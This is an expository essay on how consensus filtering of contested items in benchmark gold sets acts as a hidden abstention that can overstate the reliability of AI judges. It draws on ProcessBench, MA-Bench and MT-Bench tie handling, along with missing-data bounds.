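# Consensus filtering as hidden abstention in evaluator scoring

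## How evaluators are scored and which items are left out

An evaluator is a person or an AI system that gives verdicts on the quality or correctness of work, such as a teacher who marks proofs or a language model that passes or fails another model's answers. An AI evaluator is also called a judge. Developers use judges to rank AI systems and to supply reward signals in training, so a judge's mistakes can affect both the rankings and the models being trained.

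Test builders usually measure an evaluator's reliability by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Many first drop the items on which their human labellers disagreed, a practice called consensus filtering. This avoids scoring the evaluator against a wrong answer key, but it also excuses the evaluator from the items that people found hardest to settle. Each removal can be seen as a hidden abstention, because the item drops out of the evaluator's score without a penalty or any record in the score. An evaluator ordinarily makes its own decision to abstain, whereas under consensus filtering the test builder makes that decision for every evaluator before any of them has seen the item.

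### From items to a score

A test begins with a collection of items, each a piece of work to judge, such as a solution to a maths problem or a pair of chatbot answers, one better than the other. A panel of people, usually working separately, labels the items. A rule combines their labels into one reference label per item, called the key. The items that have a key make up the gold set. The evaluator then judges the items in the gold set, and the testers count how often its verdicts match the key.

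The combining rule removes contested items, which are those on which the panel did not reach the agreement the rule requires. Whether an item counts as contested therefore depends on the rule as much as on the labels. The retention rate is the share of the original items that remains after filtering.

Suppose five experts each look for the first step that contains an error in a ten-step solution to a maths problem. Three name step 2, one names step 4, and one finds no error. The common rules treat these five labels as follows.

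| Rule | What it requires | Result for this item |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All five labels match | Removed |
| Four matching labels | At least four of the five match | Removed |
| Three matching labels | At least three of the five match | Kept, with step 2 as the key |
| Majority | More than half of the labels match | Kept, with step 2 as the key |
| Removal of ties only | One label is more frequent than any other | Kept, with step 2 as the key |

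With five labels, requiring a majority is the same as requiring three matching labels, but with seven labels a majority is four. If one label changed so that only two experts named step 2 and the other three gave three different answers, every rule except the last would remove the item. The last rule would keep it with two of the five votes.

Agreement also depends on the size of the panel and how specific the labels are. If the builders had hired only three of the five experts, three of the ten possible trios would have returned three different labels and left the item without a key. If the builders had asked only whether the solution contains an error, four experts would have answered yes and one no.

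These choices can determine whether most of a dataset is kept. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) has five human labels for each conversation turn, and all five matched on only about 25 per cent of the data. A unanimity rule would have excluded the other three quarters. The paper instead sorts items by level of agreement. Another option is adjudication, in which a further procedure, such as discussion or a senior expert's ruling, gives a contested item a label. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of risk awareness in AI agents, reviewers ruled on the unresolved cases, and only eight of 251 items dropped out.

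### Why test builders filter

The simplest reason to filter items by consensus is that a wrong key marks a correct verdict as wrong. If one key in ten is wrong, a perfect evaluator scores 90 per cent, and an evaluator that shares the panel's mistakes can score higher. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) lists three sources of bad keys: careless labelling, unclear guidelines, and items that reasonable people read differently. Its toy example of the third is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". A test with many such items can also lead to false claims of superhuman performance, because a model can learn to predict the most popular label while each human reports only their own judgement.

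Errors in the answer key also shrink the measured differences between evaluators. Suppose verdicts are yes-or-no, an evaluator's true accuracy is a, and a share e of the key's answers are wrong, independently of the evaluator's errors. The evaluator matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e). The measured gap between two evaluators is therefore the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.1, true accuracies of 95 and 90 per cent are measured as 86 and 82 per cent. On items where the key is no better than a coin flip, the gap disappears, and those items add only chance variation to the score.

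Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found this kind of masking when they revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to minimise label errors and ambiguity. The cleaned versions exposed failures by leading models on tasks as simple as elementary-level word problems. A clean key can make a test harsher, so not every filter makes the evaluator look better.

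Deleting disputed items is also cheaper than adjudicating them. For *LSR-BEN*, a benchmark of errors in scientific and logical reasoning, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid annotators 2 US dollars per label, for about ten minutes' work. The 3,595 retained items and a discard rate of about 15 per cent imply some 4,200 items at the start. Three labels on each would take about 2,100 hours and cost about 25,000 dollars, before anyone discusses a disagreement. Adjudication adds another round of labour, often from the people in shortest supply on the project, while deletion adds none.

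These are good reasons to filter, but disagreement is only a proxy for difficulty, so some hard items remain in the gold set. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, model hard items as ones that annotators label by flipping coins. If the coins are fair, the chance that k annotators all agree on a hard item is 2 × (1/2)^k, which is one in four for three annotators. For every three hard items they disagree on, about one more enters the gold set. If three annotators disagree on 150 of 1,000 items, the model predicts that about 50 of the remaining 850 are also coin flips, or about 6 per cent of the gold set. Real annotators are not fair coins, and accidental agreement is rarer on questions with many possible answers.

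### ProcessBench

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, illustrates the whole procedure. As in the worked example above, evaluators read a step-by-step solution to a maths problem and name the earliest step that contains an error, or declare every step correct. Evaluators are asked for the earliest error because later steps become hard to judge. A step can follow validly from an earlier wrong number, and experts could disagree about whether to call it correct.

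The problems come from four public test sets. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, while MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH include competition or Olympiad problems. Twelve open language models generated the solutions. The sample is balanced between solutions with right and wrong final answers, since a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step.

The panelists all had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. They still hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, which slowed their labeling and lowered its quality. The builders therefore gave them reference solutions and answers, so the disagreements that remained are more striking.

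Three experts first labelled each solution. If all three placed the error at the same step, or all three found no error, the solution went into the gold set with that label. If they differed, the builders added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, stopping as soon as three labels matched. If no three of the five labels matched, as in a 2, 2 and 1 split, they discarded the solution. They discarded about 30 per cent of solutions overall for this reason. They also removed solutions that had a wrong final answer but in which the panel had found no error. These made up less than 1 per cent and came mostly from the Olympiad-level sets.

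The finished benchmark holds 3,400 solutions. If these are the 70 per cent that were kept, roughly 4,900 solutions were labelled and 1,450 were discarded. Each discarded solution had received five expert labels, the maximum, so experts produced some 7,000 labels for solutions on which no evaluator is tested. The number discarded can't be seen from the size of the benchmark, whose subsets contain exactly 400, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 solutions.

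Zheng and colleagues also published figures on how many experts it took to reach three matching labels:

| Subset | Erroneous solutions: first three agreed | Erroneous solutions: needed five | Correct solutions: first three agreed | Correct solutions: needed five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
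| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

The remaining solutions needed four experts. Agreement took longer on harder problems, and much longer on erroneous solutions than on correct ones. But these percentages cover only retained items, since the shares that needed three, four and five experts add up to 100 in each group. The discarded solutions have no row, and the 30 per cent figure covers the whole benchmark. Given the trend, the filter likely removed a larger share of the Olympiad problems than of the grade-school ones, but the figures do not establish this.

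Solution length varies down the table along with difficulty. Erroneous solutions average 5.3 steps in GSM8K and 8.9 in OlympiadBench, which gives experts more places to put the error. A correct solution has only one right label, "no error", but five experts can agree that a solution is wrong and still disagree about which step is the first error. Some of the discarded solutions may be of this kind. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include particularly challenging problems, which may have been beyond the annotators, and that removing them could bias the benchmark.

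An evaluator's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on erroneous solutions and its accuracy on correct solutions. The harmonic mean is pulled toward the lower number. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged 94.1 per cent of the correct solutions and 31.0 per cent of the erroneous ones accurately, for an F1 of 46.7, where a plain average would give about 63. An evaluator that approves everything scores zero, which is a sensible guard against indiscriminate approval. The discarded solutions are not counted in either accuracy.

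Researchers still use ProcessBench, which was designed in 2024. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of the two main tests of a new step-checking model, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses it with the same F1 metric. Sun and colleagues ran much newer general models on it. With extended reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 scored 72.7 and Gemini-3.8-flash scored 83.4. The filter therefore still limits the test for models built two years later to problems that a human panel could settle in 2024. If some of the discarded problems were too hard for the panel, they are among the cases where it would be most useful to know how a strong judge behaves.

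### Filtering in newer benchmarks

Newer gold sets use other rules to similar effect. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for models that score outputs by human preference, removed 15 per cent of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better output.

In LSR-Ben, Sun and colleagues add a discussion before the filter. Three annotators mark the first faulty step and give a reason. Annotators who lack the knowledge for an item may skip it and let someone else step in, but the scoring gives evaluators no option to abstain. When the three labels differ, each annotator sees the conflicting labels and reasons and either accepts them or writes a rebuttal. The annotators then read the rebuttals and decide whether to revise their labels. After this second round, two matching labels out of three are enough for consensus. The builders discard a solution if all three labels still differ, and,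 as in ProcessBench, if its final answer is wrong but the panel found no error. Together, these two exclusions remove about 15 per cent of solutions. That is half the ProcessBench rate, but LSR-Ben has a discussion stage, a lower agreement threshold and different subject matter, so the comparison is weak evidence about which items were harder.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) filters at another point. In the benchmark, language models write military planning briefs, and a judge checks each brief against a list of pass-or-fail requirements. To test candidate judges, the researchers had four credentialed planners grade the same 190 verdicts, nineteen requirements on each of ten briefs. The planners split two against two on 26 verdicts, and the researchers computed the judge's agreement with the panel on the other 164, retaining 86 per cent.

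On those 164 items, the chosen judge matched the majority 78.0 per cent of the time. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if two graders passed and failed items at the same rates but independently of each other. The panel failed 66 per cent of the items and the judge failed 57 per cent, which puts c at about 0.52 and kappa at 0.54. They admitted a judge only if its kappa was at least 0.43, the planners' average agreement with one another, and it passed a second threshold for spotting failures. The judge that met both requirements then graded every brief in the benchmark. They disclose the 26 ties and add a check against three planners at a time, where no tie can occur.

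Disclosure of this kind lets a reader work out how many items are missing, but it does not supply the missing verdicts. At a discard rate like ProcessBench's, accuracy on the full collection could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range. This leaves open what a score on the retained items implies about the removed ones.

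## The argument that a dropped item is an uncharged abstention

A filtered score records how an evaluator did on items that a panel could settle, but readers usually take it as a measure of how the evaluator will do in general. The argument that this reading is too generous borrows two terms from selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer. A selector is the rule that decides which items receive a verdict or count towards the score. Selective accuracy is accuracy on only the items that the selector lets through. The argument has five premises:

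1. Testers compute the evaluator's score on the retained items only.
2. That score equals the selective accuracy of an evaluator whose selector is "the panel agreed".
3. The evaluator is less accurate on the dropped items than on the retained ones.
4. In use, the evaluator will meet items like the dropped ones and will have to handle them.
5. The reported score charges nothing for the dropped items.

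The conclusion is that the score overstates how well the evaluator performs in use.

No published work appears to set out this whole argument or to call a dropped item an abstention, but several supply parts of it, and the mathematics comes from work on missing data. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of offensive-language datasets, comes closest. Its classifier did much worse on test items with low annotator agreement, and the paper warns that a system can score well on a benchmark simply because the benchmark lacks hard examples. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the related practice of collapsing several human ratings of an item into one gold label before validating a judge.

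### How far off the score can be

Let r be the retention rate, a the evaluator's accuracy on retained items and d its accuracy on dropped items. Then

full accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × d

The reported score is a. Subtracting full accuracy from it gives

overstatement = (1 − r) × (a − d)

The filtered score is much too high only if the filter removes many items and the evaluator does much worse on them than on the rest. If the evaluator does better on the removed items, the filtered score is too low.

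Suppose the filter keeps 70 of 100 items and the evaluator is right on 80 per cent of those, or 56 items. The evaluator's accuracy on all 100 items is 56 per cent if it is wrong on all 30 dropped items, 71 per cent if it is right on half of them, and 86 per cent if it is right on all of them. If it is right on half, the reported 80 per cent is 9 points too high.

The range from 56 to 86 per cent is the kind of worst-case bound economists use for surveys with missing answers. Manski (2026) derives it in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* by the same split into observed and missing cases. The data determine the first term and the missing share, but not the outcomes in the missing cases, which could lie anywhere between the extremes. The width of the bound therefore equals the missing share, here 30 points. A gold set ten times the size with the same retention rate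 would give a more precise estimate of a, but the bound would still be 30 points wide.

Many researchers find such ranges too wide to be of use. The statistician William Cochran helped to propose a worst-case analysis of survey non-response in 1954, and by 1977 he thought the resulting values too large to be useful. The usual alternative is to assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. Manski objects that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and that stronger assumptions in general buy sharper conclusions at the price of credibility. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of this approach, recommends adding assumptions in stages and reporting how much each one narrows the range. For the example above, that gives:

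| Assumption about the dropped items | Accuracy on dropped items | Full accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 56–86% |
| The evaluator does no better on them than on retained items | 0–80% | 56–80% |
| It also does at least as well as a coin flip | 50–80% | 71–80% |
| It does equally well on dropped and retained items | 80% | 80% |

Anyone who reads the filtered score as full accuracy relies on the last row. The second row is a weak form of premise 3 and seems the easiest to defend, but it is still an assumption. The coin-flip row suits only yes-or-no verdicts, and even then an evaluator can be wrong more than half the time if the hard items share a feature that misleads it. An evaluator that must locate the first error in a ten-step solution has eleven possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 9 per cent of the time, and the floor would be about 59 per cent. All four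 rows also apply only if each dropped item has a right answer.

The formula describes the original collection, while premise 4 concerns the items the evaluator scores in use. If a panel would disagree on a share s of those items, and a and d stay the same, the overstatement is s × (a − d). When a − d is 30 points, the overstatement is 3 points if s is a tenth and 15 points if s is half. A benchmark's discard rate may not be a good estimate of s. ProcessBench, for instance, balanced its solutions between right and wrong final answers, a mix that a deployed judge may never be given.

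Readers can compute a bound only if they know the retention rate, and many studies don't disclose enough to work it out. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 medical studies in which an expert panel decided who had a disease. Only 29 reported how the panel handled disagreements.

Even a published retention rate can mislead if it counts the wrong unit. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark for detecting false claims in AI-generated text, keeps a text only if two AI annotators agree on every claim in it. This retains 75.6 per cent of the texts but only 60.8 per cent of the claims, because a long text gives the annotators more chances to disagree. The retained texts average 4.3 claims and the removed ones, by subtraction, 8.5. The worst-case range for a score computed per claim is therefore 39 points wide,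 not the 24 implied by the retention rate for texts. But many of the removed claims may be easy ones that shared a text with a single disputed claim, which weakens the case for premise 3 in this benchmark.

Adjudication narrows the range by supplying the missing keys. In *AURA-Eval*, three annotators labelled each item, and they agreed unanimously on 165 of the 243 items in the final set. Keeping only those 165 of the original 251 items would have made the range about 34 points wide. Using majority labels and rulings on unresolved cases reduces it to about 3 points, provided one trusts the rulings.

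### Scores that are not plain accuracies

The formula applies to averages over items, but a benchmark's headline score is often something else. ProcessBench's F1 score, for example, combines two accuracies, each with its own retention rate, and Zheng and colleagues give only the overall discard rate. A discarded solution also has no key, so nobody knows which accuracy it would have counted toward.

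A rough calculation is still possible if we assume the filter kept 70 per cent of each group. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has an F1 of 46.7 on OlympiadBench, and its bounds are then 66 to 96 per cent for correct solutions and 22 to 52 per cent for erroneous ones. The harmonic means of the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds give an F1 between about 33 and 67. This range of 34 points is slightly larger than the 30 per cent of items assumed missing.

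MA-Bench reports one score that fits the formula, raw agreement, and one that doesn't, chance-corrected kappa. Its judge's raw agreement of 78.0 per cent means the judge matched the majority on 128 of the 164 verdicts that had one. Adding back the 26 ties puts raw agreement on all 190 verdicts between 67 and 81 per cent. The judge's kappa of 0.54 can't be split into a retained part and a dropped part, because restoring the ties would also change how often the judge and the panel pass or fail items, and therefore the agreement expected by chance. Trying every possible outcome for the 26 ties gives a kappa between about 0.32 and 0.62.

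A score may need separate corrections for chance agreement and for dropped items. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 AI judges and found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Computing kappa on a filtered gold set corrects for chance agreement but still leaves out the contested items.

### The panel's selector and the evaluator's own

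Premise 2 is true as arithmetic, since the average over 70 items is the same whoever picked them. But the evaluator did not choose to skip the other 30, and it might have given a verdict on every one. Those items were dropped because the panel disagreed on them, and that information is unavailable when the evaluator works alone. To reproduce the evaluator's filtered score in use, someone would have to convene a panel for each incoming item and pass on only those it agreed on. The panel would already have labeled those items, so the evaluator would hardly be needed.

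The panel also has information that no abstaining evaluator could have. The closest formal parallel is in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, where Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) study how well a classifier that may decline to answer would have scored if it had been forced to answer everything. They call this the counterfactual score and treat the withheld answers as missing data. In their example, a company offers a free image classifier, which may refuse hard images, and a paid version that answers all of them. A customer who has tried only the free version wants to know how good the paid one is.

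Choe and colleagues show that the counterfactual score can be estimated under two conditions. First, for any given item, the decision to abstain must be independent of how well the hidden answer would have scored. This holds on fresh test data because the classifier has no access to the correct label. Second, the classifier must have at least a small chance of answering every kind of item. If it always refuses some kind, its hidden answers there could be arbitrarily bad, and no one could tell from the data.

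Consensus filtering can break both conditions. If almost any panel would split on some kind of item, the gold set will contain almost no examples of it. Retention is also not independent of the key, because the panel's labels determine both. Suppose 60 per cent of qualified experts would pass an item, 40 per cent would fail it, and the rule requires four matching labels out of five. About 42 per cent of randomly drawn panels would keep the item, and 79 per cent of those would make "pass" the key. Among the panels that drop it, only 60 per cent would have a bare majority for "pass". An evaluator that always passes this item would therefore match the panel's majority 79 per cent of the time when the item is kept and 60 per cent when it is dropped, although its verdict is the same in both cases.

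This matters for premise 3 because an evaluator can appear to do worse on contested items only because the key is less accurate there. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated a medical test on 100 ill and 100 healthy patients and then reversed 5 per cent of the reference diagnoses at random. Although the test was unchanged, its measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) fell from 97.0 to 92.9 per cent, and its measured specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell from 85.0 to 79.4 per cent. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* reports that automatic metrics track human scores better where the humans agree more. The weaker match on contested items could likewise come from noisier labels as well as harder items.

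Consensus filtering also drops items because they lack a key, even though testers can easily run the evaluator on them, whereas a classifier that abstains gives no answer to an item that has a key. Medical statisticians separate these problems. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, distinguish an inconclusive result on the test under study from a missing result on the reference standard, which corresponds to the key. Leaving out patients with in-between test results may make a test look more accurate than it is.

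Leaving out items that lack a reference result can bias scores in either direction. In some studies, doctors are more likely to order the reference test when the new test is positive, and leaving out the patients who didn't get it then overstates sensitivity and understates specificity. For example, suppose a new test is right on 80 of 100 ill patients and 80 of 100 healthy ones. If doctors order the reference test for every positive result and half of the negative ones, measured sensitivity rises from 80 to 89 per cent and measured specificity falls from 80 to 67 per cent. Panels that label items without seeing the evaluator's verdicts avoid this particular bias.

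The panel's selector is also not the best one for the evaluator, because it picks items that people agree on, which are not always the items that the evaluator gets right. In the example with 71 per cent full accuracy, the evaluator is right on 56 of the 70 retained items and 15 of the 30 dropped ones. If it could identify its correct answers perfectly, it could answer 70 of those 71 items and reach a selective accuracy of 100 per cent. Choosing 70 items at random would give 71 per cent on average. The panel's selector gives 80 per cent, less than a third of the way from random to perfect choice. An overconfident evaluator could choose worse than at random. If it answered all 29 items that it gets wrong and only 41 that it gets right, it would score 59 per cent. The evaluator could therefore score above or below the filtered score if it chose 70 items itself.

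Agreement is also an imperfect guide to correctness. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) study panels of AI judges and develop a risk score for individual items, partly to catch those on which the panel largely agrees but may be wrong. Such items exist partly because judges share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the standard formula, n judges with average correlation ρ carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these ten are equivalent to about 3.5. These results concern AI panels, and human experts may share fewer mistakes or different ones, but the filter keeps an item whenever a panel agrees on a wrong label.

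"Abstention" fairly describes how consensus filtering affects the score, but it is a poor description of the evaluator's behaviour. Few people would accept a benchmark that let each evaluator skip 30 per cent of the items without reporting this in its score. Consensus filtering leaves the same gap in the record, but readers cannot tell from the pattern of omissions whether the evaluator recognises its own limits.

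### Two judges with the same score

Suppose two judges evaluate 100 items, of which a panel agreed on 70 and split on 30. Suppose also that a later investigation establishes the correct answer for every contested item. Each judge gets 63 of the agreed items right. On the contested items, Judge A flags 24 as too uncertain to call and gets three of the other six right. Judge B gives a confident verdict on all 30 and gets 15 right.

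| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed items | 63 right, 7 wrong | 63 right, 7 wrong |
| Contested items | 3 right, 3 wrong, 24 flagged | 15 right, 15 wrong |
| Filtered score | 90% | 90% |
| All items | 66 right, 10 wrong, 24 flagged | 78 right, 22 wrong |

Both judges have a filtered score of 90 per cent, so a user cannot choose between them on that score. Judge B gets twelve more items right. Judge A makes twelve fewer errors but flags 24 items, so it is preferable if a flag is less than half as bad as a wrong verdict. A laboratory that uses the judge to reward a model in training might accept Judge B's errors, while a hospital that uses it to check treatment advice might not.

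The example favours Judge A, because a real judge that flags contested items will also flag some that the panel found easy. Suppose it flags ten of the agreed items, nine of which it would have judged correctly. A test that counts a flag as a miss would then give it 54 out of 70, or 77 per cent, and rank it well below Judge B. The filter has removed the 30 items on which flagging was most likely to help and kept the 70 on which it mostly loses points. Developers who select judges by such a score will favour judges that always answer.

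*NepPlural* (2026), a benchmark of Nepali comments about migration, contains a real case of this kind. Language models had to assign each comment to one of several personas, such as a supporter of migration. On comments where both human reference annotators had chosen a persona, the models had F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. On the full gold set they scored only 0.47 to 0.50, because they confidently assigned personas to 116 comments that people judged to express none. Models that were allowed to abstain recognised most of those comments, with F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.87, but they also wrongly abstained on 4.9 to 15.8 per cent of the comments that did express a persona.

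The parallel is inexact because the annotators agreed that the 116 comments had no persona, so these items were not contested, and because the two sets of scores use slightly different references. But the models' main weakness was on the comments that the narrower score excluded, so that score did not show it.

### The objection that every evaluator shares the filter

Defenders of filtering have a strong reply, which is that every evaluator on a benchmark faces the same gold set, so the filter removes the same items for all of them. Suppose testers gave a penalty of 1 for each wrong verdict and c for each dropped item. An evaluator's average loss would be r × (1 − a) + (1 − r) × c, where r is the share of items kept and a is the evaluator's accuracy on them. The second term is the same for everyone, so it would lower every score by the same amount without changing the ranking. Most people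 consult a benchmark to choose between evaluators. For them the filter looks harmless, and even helpful, since it removes items on which incorrect answer keys would obscure the differences between evaluators.

This reply shows that applying the same penalty to every dropped item would not correct a ranking, but the original argument still applies to three uses of the score.

A filtered score is often used to decide whether an evaluator is good enough, which a ranking can't show. MA-Bench's chosen judge cleared the admission bar of 0.43 with a kappa of 0.54, but counting the 26 ties could put its kappa anywhere from 0.32 to 0.62. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reduce this doubt by comparing the judge with the majority of three planners at a time, which gives an average kappa of 0.46, still above the bar but closer to it. The held-out fourth planner, scored the same way, averages 0.52. Some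 of the judge's drop from 0.54 to 0.46 may come from using three planners instead of four, so the check doesn't isolate the effect of the ties.

Filtering also raises human scores, which complicates claims that an evaluator has reached human level. Under a unanimity rule, every panelist agrees with the key on all retained items by construction. People outside the original labelling process also look more consistent after filtering; in *MUCH*, where AI annotators did the filtering, agreement between human checkers rose from a kappa of 0.797 to 0.922 once the disputed texts were removed. An evaluator may therefore compare less well with humans on a filtered set than on the full collection, even though its own score is too high.

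The shared-filter reply also fails when people compare scores from gold sets with different retention rates. Suppose two collections are equally difficult, but the first gold set keeps 70 per cent of its items and the second keeps 95 per cent. One evaluator scores 80 per cent on the first set, and another scores 78 per cent on the second. If both are right on half of the dropped items, their accuracies on the full collections are 71.0 and 76.6 per cent, so the second evaluator is more accurate despite its lower score.

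A single study can yield several such gold sets. McHugh and colleagues reanalysed a 447-patient trial of a sepsis test. When the three outside experts and the doctors at the patient's own hospital all had to agree, 290 patients (64.9 per cent) remained. When only a majority of the outside experts had to agree, 410 (91.7 per cent) remained. Forcing a diagnosis on everyone kept all 447. Accuracy figures from the first and last groups are not comparable, because the first group has clearer cases and more reliable diagnoses.

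Finally, rankings can change if evaluators behave differently on contested items. If r is the retention rate, the difference in full accuracy between two evaluators is r times their difference on retained items plus (1 − r) times their difference on dropped items. The ranking reverses if the leader on retained items trails on dropped items by more than r / (1 − r) times its lead. At a retention rate of 70 per cent the multiplier is about 2.3, so a 3-point lead is reversed only if the leader is more than 7 points behind on dropped items. The same lead would require a deficit of more than 19 points at MA-Bench's 86 per cent, and more than 91 points at AURA-Eval's 97 per cent, where a reversal is almost impossible.

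Whether evaluators differ that much on contested items depends on the task, but they did in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), where human examiners and AI judges marked essays from the Thai bar exam. The AI judges agreed with one another more than the examiners did, and the whole gap came from three of the fifteen graded items, which depended on a point that the marking regulations did not address. One examiner read the rule differently from the other two. Of 26 AI judges, 22 scored in or near the range of the two examiners who agreed, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. On the other twelve items, agreement was 0.73 among the humans and 0.79 among the AI judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the study treats the two panels as equally stable. A filter that removed the three contested items would have hidden the one point on which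 the choice of graders affected the marks.

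## What happens to judge scores on ties and contested items

The argument holds only if evaluators do worse on dropped items than on retained ones. Benchmark builders drop some items because the panel could not agree on them, and testers drop others because the judge called a tie or changed its verdict when asked again. These two groups of items can differ, since a judge may rule correctly on an item that divided the panel and waver on one that people settle easily.

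### Ties in MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of AI judges with people, shows how much the treatment of ties can change a score. In the first of its two datasets, MT-Bench, six chatbots answered 80 two-turn questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted for the better of two answers or called a tie. The second dataset was a sample of about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the replies.

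The judges had a strong position bias, usually in favour of whichever answer came first. On pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2 per cent and Claude-v1 23.8 per cent. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues therefore asked each judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded a win only when the judge preferred the same answer both times. They counted reversed verdicts as ties, so a tie in their data can mean either that the judge rated the answers equal or that its verdict depended on the order.

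They reported agreement in two ways, once with ties and once with only the votes in which both sides picked a winner. Their headline claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80 per cent of the time, uses the second. The MT-Bench figures for agreement with a human are:

| Who is compared with a human | First turn, with ties | First turn, without | Second turn, with ties | Second turn, without |
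|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, comparing the two answers | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4, grading each answer alone | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |
| Another human | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |

Removing ties raises every agreement rate by 15 to 25 points. When ties are included and GPT-4 grades each answer alone, it agrees with a human less often than another human does, by 3 points on the first turn and 8 on the second. Once ties are removed, GPT-4 agrees more often than the other human on both turns.

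In first-turn comparisons, GPT-4 matched about 886 of all 1,343 votes (66 per cent) and about 730 of the 859 votes without ties (85 per cent). It therefore matched about 156 of the 484 removed votes, or 32 per cent. The overstatement formula multiplies the removed share, 36 per cent, by the 53-point gap between the match rates on kept and removed votes, which gives the 19-point difference between the two scores.

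But at least one side called a tie on every removed vote, so the 32 per cent is the share on which GPT-4 and the humans both called a tie, not an ordinary accuracy. If the two sides had called ties independently, they would have matched on at most 11 per cent of these votes. The same arithmetic gives a match rate of 27 per cent between two humans, so GPT-4's ties coincide with people's ties about as often as one person's coincide with another's. This suggests that many of the removed pairs really were close.

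Part of the 19-point rise also comes from reducing the number of possible verdicts from three to two. Random judges agree 33 per cent of the time with three verdicts and 50 per cent with two. Corrected for chance at those rates, GPT-4's agreement with people rises from 0.49 to 0.70. Had it stayed at 0.49, raw agreement without ties would have been about 75 per cent. So 8 or 9 of the 19 points come from the higher chance level, and the other 10 or so from removing votes on which GPT-4 and people matched less well.

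On the Arena votes, the judges also differ in how often they commit themselves:

| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Share of votes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

The three judges are within 4 points of one another when ties are excluded, but GPT-4 leads Claude by 11 points when they are included. Most of that lead comes from coverage. If Claude had left as many votes standing as GPT-4 did, and had still matched people at its own rates, its agreement with ties included would have been about 62 per cent. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues remark that GPT-4 gave far more non-tied votes and showed less position bias.

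Human ties account for some of these omissions. But the people in the sample must have picked a winner on at least 1,944 votes, because both they and GPT-4 did so on that many. Claude picked a winner on only 1,475 of the votes with a human preference, so it tied or reversed itself on at least 470 or so. If these were all reversals, a user who asked Claude once, with the answers in random order, would have got a verdict matching the human's on half of them. Claude would then have matched at most about 76 per cent of all human preferences, compared with the 84 per cent in the table.

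A reversal is the clearest case of a dropped item that a judge handles badly, because one of the two verdicts is wrong whatever the right answer is, and users who ask only once will not know which one they have.

Testers can count reversals against a judge instead of dropping them. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge credit for position robustness only if it picks the correct answer in both orders. On a hard subset of 245 items, the best and worst of seven judges were 71.2 points apart on this measure. The subset contains only items that at least one judge got wrong, which exaggerates the spread. Still, a score that excludes ties would have left the reversals out.

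Closeness also affects agreement on non-tied votes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues grouped these votes by which two chatbots had written the answers. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70 per cent for chatbots with similar win rates to nearly 100 per cent for those furthest apart. Agreement is presumably lower still on tied votes. But in some close pairs, neither answer is better. In pilot studies for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, annotators struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, and the researchers dropped the ranking question because it mostly added noise. If a judge picks a winner in such a pair, its only mistake may be failing to call a tie.

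### Unstable answers in JudgeProfile

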